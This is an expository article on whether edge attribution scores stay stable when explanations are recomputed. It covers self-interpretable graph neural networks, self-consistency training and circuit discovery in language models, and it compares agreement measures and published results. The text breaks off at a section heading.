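# Consistency of attribution scores across repeated explanations, as a training objective and as a test of explanation quality

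## What it means for an edge to stay important

An attribution method scores each part of an input or model by how much it contributes to the model's output. On graphs, the scored parts are usually edges, such as the bonds in a molecule or the links in a social network. Other methods score the connections through which one component of a neural network feeds another. In both cases, people read the scores as an explanation and take the high-scoring edges to be the ones the model relies on.

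That reading assumes that recomputing the scores would give much the same result, and often it doesn't. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, using molecules from the BENZENE benchmark. A graph neural network (GNN), which computes on nodes and the links between them, scores the bonds of a molecule and predicts the molecule's class from the graph weighted by those scores. The researchers then feed the weighted molecule back into the same model to get a second explanation. Some bonds that scored high the first time can score low the second time, and other bonds can score high instead. The researchers don't retrain the model between the two passes, and the scoring step at this stage involves no randomness.

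If a bond drops out of the second explanation, the model may never have relied on it, and its first score may have been an accident of the surrounding structure. Or the model may have used the bond on the full molecule but not on the reduced one, in which case both explanations are right. This matters in practice because some researchers now train models until the two explanations match, and others discard whatever fails to recur. But "computed again" can refer to several different experiments, and "the same" to several different measures, so both terms need definitions before the disagreement makes sense.

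### Edges of an input graph

The model in the BENZENE case is a self-interpretable graph neural network (SI-GNN), which first scores the edges and then predicts from the graph weighted by those scores.

An encoder turns each node $i$ into a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, its embedding. GNNs pass messages along edges, so the embedding reflects the node's neighbourhood as well as the node. An explainer then takes the embeddings at the two ends of an edge and returns a score:

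$$m_{ij} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([\mathbf{h}_i ; \mathbf{h}_j])\big)$$

Here MLP is a small feed-forward network, and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. Together, the scores form the mask, $M$. The model multiplies each edge by its score to get the weighted graph $G_s = G \odot M$. It then runs the encoder over that graph, pools the node embeddings into a single vector and passes the vector to a classifier.

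Re-explanation runs $G_s$ through the first two steps again to produce a second mask. Messages now travel along weakened edges, so the embeddings shift, and the scores may shift too. Self-consistency is the agreement between the two masks. Most SI-GNNs sample edges at random according to their scores during training, but use the scores directly once trained, so any difference between the two masks then comes only from the changed input.

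A plain classification loss does not stop a model from scoring every edge near 1. Most SI-GNNs therefore add conciseness regularization, a penalty of strength β on how much importance the model assigns. In the general form, training maximises $I(G_s;Y) - \beta R(G_s)$, the information that the weighted graph $G_s$ carries about the label $Y$ minus the penalty. Tai and colleagues work with four models that differ mainly in the penalty. SMGNN penalises the average edge score, GSAT penalises scores that deviate from a fixed prior probability, and GAT has no penalty. CAL adds terms from causal inference. After training, it also makes its final prediction from the full graph, so its scores are less closely tied to its output. A weak penalty allows redundant edges, which receive importance although the prediction does not need them.

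### Edges inside a network

In the other setting, the edges are connections between the components of a trained network, usually a language model. The researcher looks for a circuit, a subset of those edges said to carry out one task. A typical task is subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

The direct way to score an edge is activation patching, which runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces what flows along one edge with what flowed there on a corrupted prompt ("The key on the cabinet"), and measures how much the model's preference for "are" changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge per input, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical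 Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), so scoring every edge on a thousand prompts would take about 65 million passes.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces this with an estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, with clean activation $z_u$ and corrupted activation $z'_u$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $L(s)$ is the loss on the clean prompt $s$ and the gradient is taken at the input of $v$. In words, the score multiplies how much the activation would change by how steeply the loss responds to a change at that point. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, took the absolute value of each score, averaged over prompt pairs and kept the top $k$ edges. Averaged over three tasks, the method recovered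 published circuits better than ACDC, a slower algorithm that patches edges one after another. The individual estimates were not very good, though. On a small model that completes code documentation, the EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

One reason is that a slope at a single point can mislead. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean activation, EAP returns a score near zero even when swapping in the corrupted activation would change the loss a great deal. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over $m$ points on a straight line between the corrupted input and the clean one:

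$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript $u$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, so the model runs on blends of these embeddings. Hanna and colleagues found that five points were enough in their tests.

A bond's score applies to one molecule, whereas a connection in a language model is present on every prompt, so researchers average its score over a dataset and then apply a cut-off to decide which edges enter the circuit. Méloux and colleagues argue that such a circuit is a statistical estimate and needs error bars, because an edge's effect varies with the prompt and the corruption, the average only estimates a population value, and the cut-off can turn a small change in that average into a different set of edges. An SI-GNN uses its scores to make predictions, so training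 it to produce steadier scores changes the model. EAP scores are estimated from outside the model, so more data or a better estimator can make them steadier without changing the model.

### What changed since the last round

A round is one computation of the scores. Readers learn very little from the claim that an edge "survived three rounds" unless they know what changed between rounds.

| What changed | Where researchers use it | What a lost edge could reveal |
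|---|---|---|
| The input, because the model receives its own explanation (re-explanation) | SI-GNNs | The score came from the edge's surroundings, or the edge stopped mattering once others faded |
| The data sample | Circuits | The sample is too small to fix the average, or different prompts use different mechanisms |
| The random seed of training | SI-GNNs | Two trained models rely on different evidence, or a weak size penalty let in arbitrary extras |
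| The settings: estimator, averaging rule, type of corruption | Circuits | The method produced the edge, or the new settings ask a different question |
| The graph, after pruning some edges | Both | The edge worked only together with one that is gone (an edge that *gains* importance may be a backup edge, able to do the missing one's job) |
| The training step | Both | The model has learned something else in the meantime |

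The instability in every row has at least one harmless interpretation, and in most rows it also has a damaging one, which is much of why people disagree about instability. For instance, a new seed produces a new model, and two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead identify redundancy, which results from weak conciseness constraints, as the root cause of the inconsistency between seeds.

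For circuits, the explanation is usually repeated by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and scoring everything again. Some prompts then appear twice and others drop out. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same task and looked only at the sign. Excluding edges with an average score of practically zero, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others when the task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The figure was 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 answering multiple-choice questions. A flipped sign is a worse disagreement than a faded score because the edge appears to help the task on one sample and hurt it on another.

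The type of round can matter as much as the method under test. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from bootstrap resamples shared an average of 56% of their combined edges, compared with 80% for circuits from paraphrased prompts. The comparison is a little loose because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, so the paraphrase average leaves out that task. Still, reporting only the paraphrase figure would make the circuits look fairly stable, despite the lower overlap across bootstrap resamples.

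### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose five edges score (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1) in one round and (0.9, 0.75, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) in the next. The third edge's score has dropped sharply and the fourth's has doubled. Are the two explanations consistent?

*Mean absolute difference* averages the size of the change over all edges. The changes are 0, 0.05, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so the mean is 0.17. Tai and colleagues suggest this measure for comparing two masks. The result looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding unimportant edges with stable scores makes it smaller. With 95 more edges that score 0.1 in both rounds, the mean falls below 0.01, even though the third edge still loses its importance.

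*Jaccard overlap* compares selections and ignores the scores behind them. It is the number of edges selected in both rounds divided by the number selected in at least one. Keeping the top three gives edges 1, 2 and 3 in the first round and edges 1, 2 and 4 in the second, so the overlap is two out of four, or 0.5. That is only slightly above 0.46, the average overlap from drawing three of the five edges at random twice. The result also depends on the cut-off, since keeping the top two or the top four edges gives an overlap of 1.

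*Rank correlation* measures how closely the order of the edges matches between explanations. Only the third and fourth edges have traded places, so Spearman's coefficient is 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how many pairs of edges keep their order, is 0.8. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the raw scores is 0.65 because it also takes into account how far the third edge's score fell.

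*Inclusion frequency* is the share of rounds in which an edge is selected. With a top-three cut-off, it is 1 for the first two edges, 0.5 for the third and fourth, and 0 for the fifth, though two rounds are far too few for these values to mean much. Inclusion frequency scores each edge separately, whereas the other measures score the whole explanation, so it is well suited to filtering edges.

*Structural Hamming distance* counts the edges one would have to add or remove to turn one selection into the other, which here is 2. The raw count is hard to compare across graphs of different sizes, and dividing it by the total number of edges makes sparse selections look more similar than they are. For example, two circuits of 300 edges each in GPT-2 small with no edge in common differ on 600 of the 32,491 edges, so they agree on 98% of the edges even though their Jaccard overlap is zero.

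The same pair of rounds therefore looks stable by rank correlation, tolerable by mean difference and close to random by top-three overlap. All three figures are correct, but they suit different uses. If the model weights its input by the scores, as an SI-GNN does, the size of the changes probably matters most. If a chemist or an auditor will act on a short list of edges, the overlap between the short lists matters more, and it is best reported alongside the overlap expected by chance.

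### What stability should be compared with

Agreement between repeated explanations isn't enough to show that an explanation is good. If an SI-GNN scores every edge 1, its second pass receives the original graph again, so the second explanation must match the first. But the explanation is useless because it doesn't distinguish between edges. Researchers therefore use stability alongside measures of explanation quality, each of which has known faults.

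*Fidelity−* (FID−) is the usual test of faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation reflects what the model uses. Tai and colleagues define it as the share of graphs on which the predicted class changes when the model receives only the explanation, so lower is better. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, instead count the graphs on which the prediction switches between right and wrong. The two definitions differ only when there are more than two classes, because a change from one wrong class to another then counts only under the first. The same literature also uses FID+, which measures whether the prediction changes when the explanation is removed, so higher is better. Another measure, "unfaithfulness", compares the predicted probabilities before and after, so it also registers shifts too small to change the class.

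A raw FID− value is hard to interpret without a baseline. Christiansen and colleagues provide one by scoring random subgraphs of the same size. On a set of compounds labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, the explanations of GISST, an SI-GNN that penalises large explanations, had a FID− of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the random subgraphs. The scores varied widely over the five runs, so this is weak evidence that the explanations were worse than random, but it gives no reason to think they were better. FID− also favours explanations that keep almost the whole graph, because the prediction then rarely changes. Tai and colleagues give the example of GAT on MUTAGENICITY, another set of molecules, where FID− is an excellent 0.37% but the average edge score is 88.66%. A weighted graph may also look unlike the model's training data, in which case a changed prediction reflects the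 unfamiliar input more than the quality of the explanation.

*ROC-AUC* measures plausibility, the agreement of the scores with edges that people marked as important in advance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. If edges 1, 2 and 3 are marked in the five-edge example, the AUC is 1 in the first round and 0.83 in the second. If only 1 and 2 are marked, it is 1 in both rounds and does not reflect the changes lower in the ranking. The measure relies on the marks describing what the *model* uses, an assumption that is easiest to defend on synthetic data. In the BA-2MOTIFS benchmark, each graph is a random network joined to either a house shape or a five-node ring, and the shape alone determines the label. Tai and colleagues found on that benchmark that the edges whose scores moved under re-explanation lay mostly outside the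 shape, which first made instability look like a useful signal.

*Accuracy on the explanation alone* is the share of correct labels when the model predicts from only the explanation. FID− instead compares these predictions with the model's own earlier ones, so a model that repeats its wrong predictions can have a perfect FID− and poor accuracy.

In this literature, *sparsity* (SPA) is the average edge score, so a lower value means a more concise explanation, although the name suggests the opposite. In the five-edge example, it falls from 0.56 to 0.51.

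For circuits, the main measure is *circuit faithfulness*. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the model still prefers "are" about as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful. They looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance. They also found that two methods can produce circuits that overlap equally well with a known circuit but differ in faithfulness, which is a reason not to use any overlap measure as a stand-in for quality.

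A circuit's faithfulness depends on how many edges it may keep, so Nikankin and colleagues report two summaries over a range of sizes, both from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve and rewards edges that help the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the ideal value of 1. It also penalises a circuit that does better than the full model, which can happen when the circuit omits edges that hurt performance. Méloux and colleagues use a coarser measure, the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. They also report its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to show how much the error varies between rounds.

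### Four views of a changed score

One view is that models should be trained to give consistent explanations. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fine-tune SI-GNNs with a loss that penalises any difference between the first explanation and the second, and they report better explanations as a result. Later work by Tai and colleagues on self-inconsistency leaves the trained model unchanged and marks down each edge according to how much its score moved between explanations. People who work on circuits more often repeat the scoring on resampled data and keep only the edges that recur, as Nikankin and colleagues do with edges whose sign stays the same. This approach resembles stability selection, an older statistical method. The remaining view is that an edge's importance should be allowed to change, since it may matter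 only on some inputs or only after another edge has been removed, and that forcing the scores to agree would hide a true fact about the model.

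## Training a model to repeat its own explanation

Researchers usually train SI-GNNs to predict correctly and, in most designs, to produce a concise mask. They test faithfulness only after training, by checking whether the model would reach the same prediction from its own explanation. Tai and colleagues base their case for self-consistency on this mismatch between training and evaluation. This is a reasonable starting point, because if users will reject explanations that fail a test, training should take that test into account.

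In its current form, though, the test is a poor training target because FID− measures only whether the predicted class changed. A tiny adjustment to the model's weights almost never changes the class, so the gradient is almost always zero. Edge scores are continuous, so a loss on the difference between the first and second masks does provide a usable gradient. One could instead penalise changes in predicted probabilities, which are also continuous, but a binary classifier outputs only one probability for the whole graph. A mask has a score for every edge, so a loss on masks gives much more detailed feedback.

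### The procedure

Training runs in two stages. The researchers first train the SI-GNN in the ordinary way, with the classification loss and whatever conciseness penalty the design includes. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the explainer and the classifier. Each fine-tuning step goes like this:

1. The model computes a first mask, $M^{(1)}$, on the original graph and a second, $M^{(2)}$, by re-explanation.
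2. The self-consistency loss takes the absolute difference between the two scores of each edge (the L1 distance between the masks).
3. Gradient descent adjusts the explainer and the classifier to lower the combined loss.

With the conciseness penalty $R$ from before, the combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \beta R + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \big| m^{(1)}_{ij} - m^{(2)}_{ij} \big|$$

where λ sets how much agreement counts relative to the rest.

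Freezing the encoder prevents it from making the masks agree by giving every node nearly the same embedding, regardless of its neighbours. The embeddings still shift as they did before when edges are weakened, so the explainer has to find scores that stay consistent despite the shift. It can still do this trivially by giving every edge the same score, which is how some models without a conciseness penalty collapse.

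### What agreement guarantees

On their project page, Tai and colleagues write the link between the two properties as an implication, with $f$ for the model's prediction and $h$ for the explanation it produces:

$$f(G_s) = f(G) \;\Longrightarrow\; h(G) = h(G_s)$$

If faithfulness implies self-consistency, then self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but a model could still be self-consistent and unfaithful. A training objective therefore needs the converse, that self-consistency leads to faithful behaviour. They argue for both claims in the same passage, but the method depends on the converse, which is the one with a short proof.

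Let $g$ denote the encoder, pooling and classifier, which run after the masking. On the original graph, the model predicts $g(G \odot M^{(1)})$. When it receives its own explanation as input, it computes a second mask and predicts $g(G \odot M^{(2)})$. If the masks are equal, $g$ receives the same input both times and must return the same prediction. An SI-GNN can fail a faithfulness test even though it already predicts from its explanation, because the test runs the whole model again and the model re-scores the edges before it predicts.

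The proof requires the second mask to replace the first, as in Tai and colleagues' definition, and the two masks to match exactly. If the model multiplied the masks instead, an edge that scored 0.8 twice would enter the second prediction with a weight of 0.64, and equal masks would guarantee equal predictions only if every score were exactly 0 or 1. If the masks match only roughly, the prediction can still change, by an amount that depends on how sensitive $g$ is to the edges whose scores changed.

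The implication does not hold in general in the direction printed on the project page. Suppose a classifier responds only to the combined weight of two bonds. The masks (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) both add up to 1.2, so they produce the same prediction, but each gives a different bond the higher importance. This could plausibly occur in a molecule with two copies of the same chemical group. Counterexamples are even easier to find when faithfulness means only that the predicted class stays the same, as it does for FID−, because any change too small to flip the class is enough.

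*On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) made the same point about methods that explain a finished GNN from outside. Most of those methods search for the smallest subgraph that preserves the GNN's prediction. But the GNN can produce the same output for the subgraph and the full graph while processing them differently, so the search can end on a subgraph that gets the right class for an unrelated reason. An early remedy was to add an alignment loss to the search, which pulls the GNN's internal representation of the subgraph towards its representation of the full graph. Researchers have tried several ways to measure the distance between the two, including shared anchor points, Gaussian mixtures and mutual information. This approach, called rationale alignment, changes which subgraph the method selects but not the GNN itself. Self-consistency training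 instead compares attribution scores and changes the model that produces them.

The proof doesn't cover CAL because CAL makes its final prediction from the full graph, so its two predictions can differ even when the masks are equal. Self-consistency training may still help CAL, but any gain in its faithfulness has to be tested experimentally.

### Where the scores settle

The explainer acts as a function that takes one mask and returns the next. Training reduces the gap between the mask it starts from, $M^{(1)}$, and the one it returns, $M^{(2)}$. If the gap reaches zero, $M^{(1)}$ is a fixed point, meaning the model would return it on every later pass. In practice the gap only becomes small, and whether later masks drift depends on whether the explainer shrinks or amplifies differences between masks. If each pass halves the difference it receives, an initial gap of 0.01 keeps every later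 mask within 0.02 of $M^{(1)}$. But if each pass doubles the difference, agreement on the second pass is little evidence of agreement on the tenth.

A score can become stable in two ways. The explainer can learn to rely on parts of the embeddings that don't change when neighbouring edges are given less weight, such as the types of the two atoms that a bond connects, which is the desired outcome. It can also push the score towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. If re-explanation lowers the sigmoid's input by 1, a score of 0.73 falls to 0.50, but a score of 0.98 falls only to 0.95, so the loss is about eight times smaller. Extreme scores therefore reduce the loss even when the explainer depends on the edge's surroundings as much as before.

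Extreme scores are also hard to undo. Every gradient that reaches the raw number, including the classification gradient, is multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.02 at a score of 0.98. Fine-tuning starts from the scores that ordinary training produced, so an edge that begins close to the wrong extreme will tend to stay there.

The three terms of the loss act differently on different edges. Suppose an edge that the prediction doesn't need has a score of 0.7 in the first mask and 0.3 in the second. The classification loss gives these scores almost no gradient. The self-consistency loss pulls the first score down and the second up, at full strength until they meet, because the slope of an absolute difference doesn't shrink as the gap closes. That loss is the same whether they meet at 0.9 or 0.1, so the conciseness penalty determines where they meet. In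 SMGNN it pushes every score down, so the two scores should meet at a low value. In GSAT it pulls scores towards the prior probability, so they should meet near the prior, which may be well above zero. If the prediction does need an edge, the classification loss pushes its score up and can hold it there against the penalty.

On BA-2MOTIFS, the scores that changed between repeated explanations were mostly those of unimportant edges. The same pattern appeared when Tai and colleagues measured SMGNN and GSAT on four datasets. If unimportant edges account for most of the change, the new loss should mostly affect those edges and, combined with a size penalty, mainly remove ones that didn't belong in the explanation. This is why training a model to repeat its explanation could improve that explanation.

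### Results on four datasets

In their later paper on self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues tabulate the effect of self-consistency training on four SI-GNNs and four datasets, BA-2MOTIFS and three sets of molecules (3MR, BENZENE and MUTAGENICITY). The baselines are ten models per design, trained with different random seeds. Each has a standard two-layer encoder, a graph isomorphism network (GIN). The table gives averages in per cent before and after self-consistency training, for models with a conciseness penalty.

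| Model | AUC, BA-2MOTIFS | AUC, 3MR | AUC, BENZENE | AUC, MUTAGENICITY | FID−, BENZENE | FID−, MUTAGENICITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 99.32 → 99.87 | 97.00 → 98.39 | 84.38 → 90.07 | 98.12 → 98.30 | 2.07 → 0.97 | 1.72 → 0.61 |
| GSAT | 99.30 → 99.30 | 98.38 → 98.91 | 90.66 → 92.80 | 99.01 → 99.38 | 1.80 → 0.74 | 1.11 → 0.17 |
| CAL, with an extra penalty | 98.64 → 98.90 | 96.25 → 97.64 | 77.64 → 89.87 | 96.39 → 97.93 | 4.97 → 3.11 | 2.06 → 4.22 |

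GAT is missing from the table because its results after training match SMGNN's to the second decimal. GAT has no penalty of its own, so the researchers added one to keep it stable. The results presumably match because GAT with a size penalty is SMGNN. The positive results therefore rest on three designs, not four.

The clearest gains are on BENZENE, where the original explanations left the most room for improvement. SMGNN's AUC rises by almost six points and GSAT's by about two, and both changes are larger than the spread between runs. CAL gains twelve points, but the researchers added a penalty to it as well as the self-consistency loss. CAL still reaches 88.74 without the penalty, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the penalty. On the other datasets, AUC was already above 96 for all three designs, and an improvement of a few tenths of a point is minor.

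The drop in FID− is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proof above nearly guarantees it for SMGNN and GSAT. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity measures favour a method that optimises faithfulness. CAL is more informative because it has no such guarantee, and its results are mixed. On MUTAGENICITY its FID− doubles while its AUC improves, and on BA-2MOTIFS its FID− falls from 17.10 to zero. This is about what one would expect, since the masks don't determine CAL's predictions.

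Accuracy doesn't fall much for most models. On MUTAGENICITY, GSAT's accuracy rises by about a percentage point, to 93.48%, and SMGNN's rises from 89.53% to 91.18%, while CAL with the extra penalty loses a third of a point. GAT loses more, nearly two points compared with the original model, when trained with the penalty it needs for stability.

The self-consistency loss may simply be an indirect way to shrink the explanation. The average edge score of SMGNN falls from 46.73% to 35.36% on BENZENE and from about 20% to 9.55% on MUTAGENICITY. The same group had already traced redundant edges to conciseness penalties that were too weak, so a larger β might have achieved much of this without a second pass. Testing this would require comparisons with models fine-tuned for equally long with λ set to zero and with models given a stronger penalty, but the reported comparison includes neither. GSAT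 offers some evidence that the loss does more than shrink explanations. Its average edge score on MUTAGENICITY rose from 44.39% to 47.09%, while its AUC and FID− both improved slightly. However, the rise is well within the spread between runs, GSAT's penalty never pushed scores to zero in the first place, and its explanations were already nearly perfect on this dataset.

The loss compares two masks from one model, so it doesn't directly train different *seeds* to agree. Training may still make them agree more as a side effect, if each seed gives arbitrary scores to edges that don't matter and training moves all of those scores to the same level. The project page shows five independently trained SMGNN models whose explanations differ considerably before fine-tuning and look alike after it, though these are chosen examples. For GSAT, the spread of the results also suggests more agreement. On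 MUTAGENICITY, the standard deviation of its average edge score falls from 6.10 to 1.41, and the spread of its AUC narrows on all four datasets. For SMGNN, the spread of AUC narrows on two datasets and widens slightly on the other two. This evidence is suggestive at best, because models with similar averages may still select different edges.

### Repeating the explanation more than once

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, developed a similar objective in parallel, borrowing the idea from language models that reassess their own answers. Their method feeds GSAT's masked graph back into its explainer several times and multiplies the successive masks, so an edge's score can fall but never rise. They present this as protection against edges that regain importance once the graph has become sparse and unfamiliar. However,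 it also prevents the scores from showing that an edge matters more to the model once others have been removed, which might be true.

They tested the method on Spurious-Motif, a benchmark designed to mislead models. Each graph joins a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) to a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane), and the motif alone determines the label. In the training data, each motif appears with a matching base with probability $b$, which the researchers set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In the test data, the base is independent of the motif. A model that learned to recognise the base will do badly on the test data, and so will an explanation that highlights the base.

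Repetition without further training raises GSAT's AUC. With a GIN encoder and $b = 0.7$, for example, the AUC rises from 74.07 to 79.73. Cai and colleagues give a theorem that optimal solutions are consistent across passes and use it to motivate a fine-tuning method, which raises the AUC to 84.00 in the same setting. The fine-tuned version beats plain GSAT in all six combinations of two encoders and three values of $b$. At $b = 0.9$, where the misleading correlation is strongest, it does slightly worse than repetition alone with both encoders, but the differences are small compared with the spread over four runs.

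The accuracy figures make these results harder to interpret. With GIN and $b = 0.9$, fine-tuning raises the AUC from 71.97 to 80.07, but accuracy falls from 44.22% to 42.47% on a three-way choice where guessing would get about a third right. The explanation points to the motif more often, but the model is no better at using it. A model that performs this poorly once the base stops being informative was probably relying on the base, and an explanation is supposed to describe the model, so it's unclear whether the higher AUC is an improvement. With the other encoder, LE, and $b = 0.7$, accuracy rises from 45.84% to 57.98% along with the AUC, which is much easier to interpret as an improvement.

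### Condensing a circuit in a language model

Researchers can also train a language model to make its circuits easier to find. This training targets the model's outputs, whereas self-consistency training targets attribution scores. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) starts from a trained model and tries to concentrate one behaviour into as few internal edges as possible. Training leaves the base weights frozen and changes only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

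In each round, the algorithm ranks the surviving edges with a version of EAP-IG and removes the lowest-scoring 30% by replacing their activations with those from the corrupted prompt. It then trains the adapter so that the model's output probabilities, computed through the remaining edges, match the original model's. It keeps the cut only if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it returns to the last accepted state and tries a cut half as large.

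In SI-GNN notation, the adapter learns to satisfy something close to $f(G_s) = f(G)$ directly, and the loss has no term for $h(G) = h(G_s)$. The algorithm recomputes the scores after every cut, and the loss does not penalize changes in an edge's rank. Senthil Kumar trains on the original model's output probabilities rather than the correct answers, because an adapter trained on the answers could learn a new way to solve the task with the remaining edges. The resulting circuit would then no longer describe the original computation.

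The experiments cover four behaviours, eight models and three seeds. At comparable accuracy, the condensed circuit is smaller than the one EAP-IG finds in the unmodified model in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without weight updates gives larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so the training accounts for most of the reduction. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small is one of the two exceptions, with 453 edges after condensation against 240 from EAP-IG. (The graph here has only 2,041 edges, because it treats the heads in a layer as sharing a single input.)

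A circuit of 13 edges is small enough for a computer to test all 8,192 subsets of its edges. Senthil Kumar ran this kind of exhaustive test on 19 circuits and found that 11 were exactly minimal, while the other eight contained unnecessary edges. Unnecessary edges matter for repeated scoring because they give the next round more ways to return a different but equally faithful selection.

Because the adapter changes the model, the condensed circuit may not be the one the original model uses. On the task of working out which of two people receives something, the condensed circuit uses 24 attention heads, 17 of which have roles documented in earlier research. A circuit of matched accuracy from the frozen model needs 61 heads, 36 of which have no documented role. In 10 of 11 comparisons, the condensed circuit also predicts the original model's errors better than a circuit from the frozen model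 with the same number of edges. It therefore retains much of the original mechanism, though Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published circuit, not a reconstruction of it. The training matches outputs but doesn't constrain how the model computes them, so two runs could produce small, faithful circuits with different edges.

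## Using unstable scores to correct an explanation

Self-consistency training treats changes in scores as errors and trains the model to avoid them. But if the scores that change belong mostly to edges that don't matter, the changes suggest which edges don't belong in the explanation. One can then lower those edges' scores without changing the model. Researchers first tried this by comparing models trained with different seeds, and later by comparing a single model's explanation with its re-explanation.

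### Averaging over several models

Tai and colleagues (2025) traced the differences between seeds to conciseness penalties too weak to remove redundant edges. The loss doesn't determine which redundant edges receive importance, so the set can differ from seed to seed.

Redundancy proved difficult to eliminate, although a stronger penalty would be the natural remedy. In their later paper on self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues attribute this to differences between graphs and to the way researchers usually choose β. A penalty strong enough to remove redundant bonds from one molecule may also remove bonds that matter for the prediction in another. Researchers also tend to pick the β with the best validation accuracy. This tends to favour a weak penalty, because redundant edges often reduce accuracy only slightly, while an overly strong penalty reduces it a lot.

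Explanation Ensemble (EE), the method from the 2025 work, leaves the redundancy in each model's scores and averages the scores across several independently trained models. Suppose a needed edge scores 0.9 in all five models, while a redundant edge scores 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other four. The needed edge then averages 0.9 and the redundant edge averages 0.26.

Averaging scores across five models works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. An edge that misleads all five keeps its high score. The average may also not describe any of the models. If one model recognises a class of molecules by a ring of atoms and another by a side group, averaging gives both structures a middling score, although neither model relies on both. That might suit a chemist who wants candidate structures to investigate, but not an auditor who wants to know how the one model in use works. An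 ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation as a single model.

### Why re-explanation moves some scores

Comparing a model with itself avoids most of these problems. It does require some reason to think that an edge whose score moves under re-explanation is less important than one whose score stays put, and Tai and colleagues look for that reason in the messages that each node receives. In an encoder that adds up those messages, such as GIN, each layer updates the embedding of node $i$ like this:

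$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{new}} = \phi\Big(\mathbf{h}_i,\ \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{h}_j\Big)$$

The sum runs over the node's neighbours, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge to neighbour $j$, and φ combines the total with the node's own embedding. Every weight is 1 on the first pass, and on the second pass each edge's weight is the score it received on the first.

An atom with three identical neighbours receives three units in the first pass. If its three bonds scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, it receives only 1.2 in the second. This changes the atom's embedding and may change the score of every bond attached to it, including the one that scored 0.9. With a two-layer encoder, the effect also reaches bonds one step further away. Tai and colleagues call this context perturbation and identify it as the direct cause of self-inconsistency. This part of their account is hard to dispute, because only the edge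 weights differ between the passes.

But context perturbation affects the whole graph, and only some scores move. To explain the difference, they propose that the edges fall into three groups:

- Positive-signal edges have some property that the model has learned to score highly, whatever surrounds them.
- Negative-signal edges have a property that reliably produces a low score.
- Context-driven edges have neither, so their scores depend mainly on the messages that happen to arrive from nearby.

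In a molecule, for example, a model might always give nitrogen–oxygen bonds a high score and carbon–hydrogen bonds a low one, while the score of a carbon–carbon bond depends on its neighbourhood. Re-explanation changes the neighbourhood, so it should change only the carbon–carbon bond's score. If important edges are mostly positive-signal edges, a change in an edge's score is evidence that the edge is unimportant.

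Tai and colleagues suggest that the signals come from features of the two end nodes, which re-explanation does not change. This is plausible for atoms but less so for BA-2MOTIFS, where the label depends on whether the graph contains a house or a ring. A link in the ring differs from a link elsewhere because of the structure around it, so a model that recognises the ring must use that structure. The links in the ring may keep their scores because, if they all score close to 1 on the first pass, the messages between them hardly weaken on the second.

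The hypothesis is also somewhat circular. One infers from an edge's stable score that it has a signal, and then uses the signal to explain the stability. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the groups from behaviour under re-explanation, that they can't identify them uniquely from the model's parameters, and that their analysis does not prove causation. A more direct test would weaken the surrounding edges at random, without using the model's own mask, and check whether the same edges kept their scores.

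### How the size penalty affects stability

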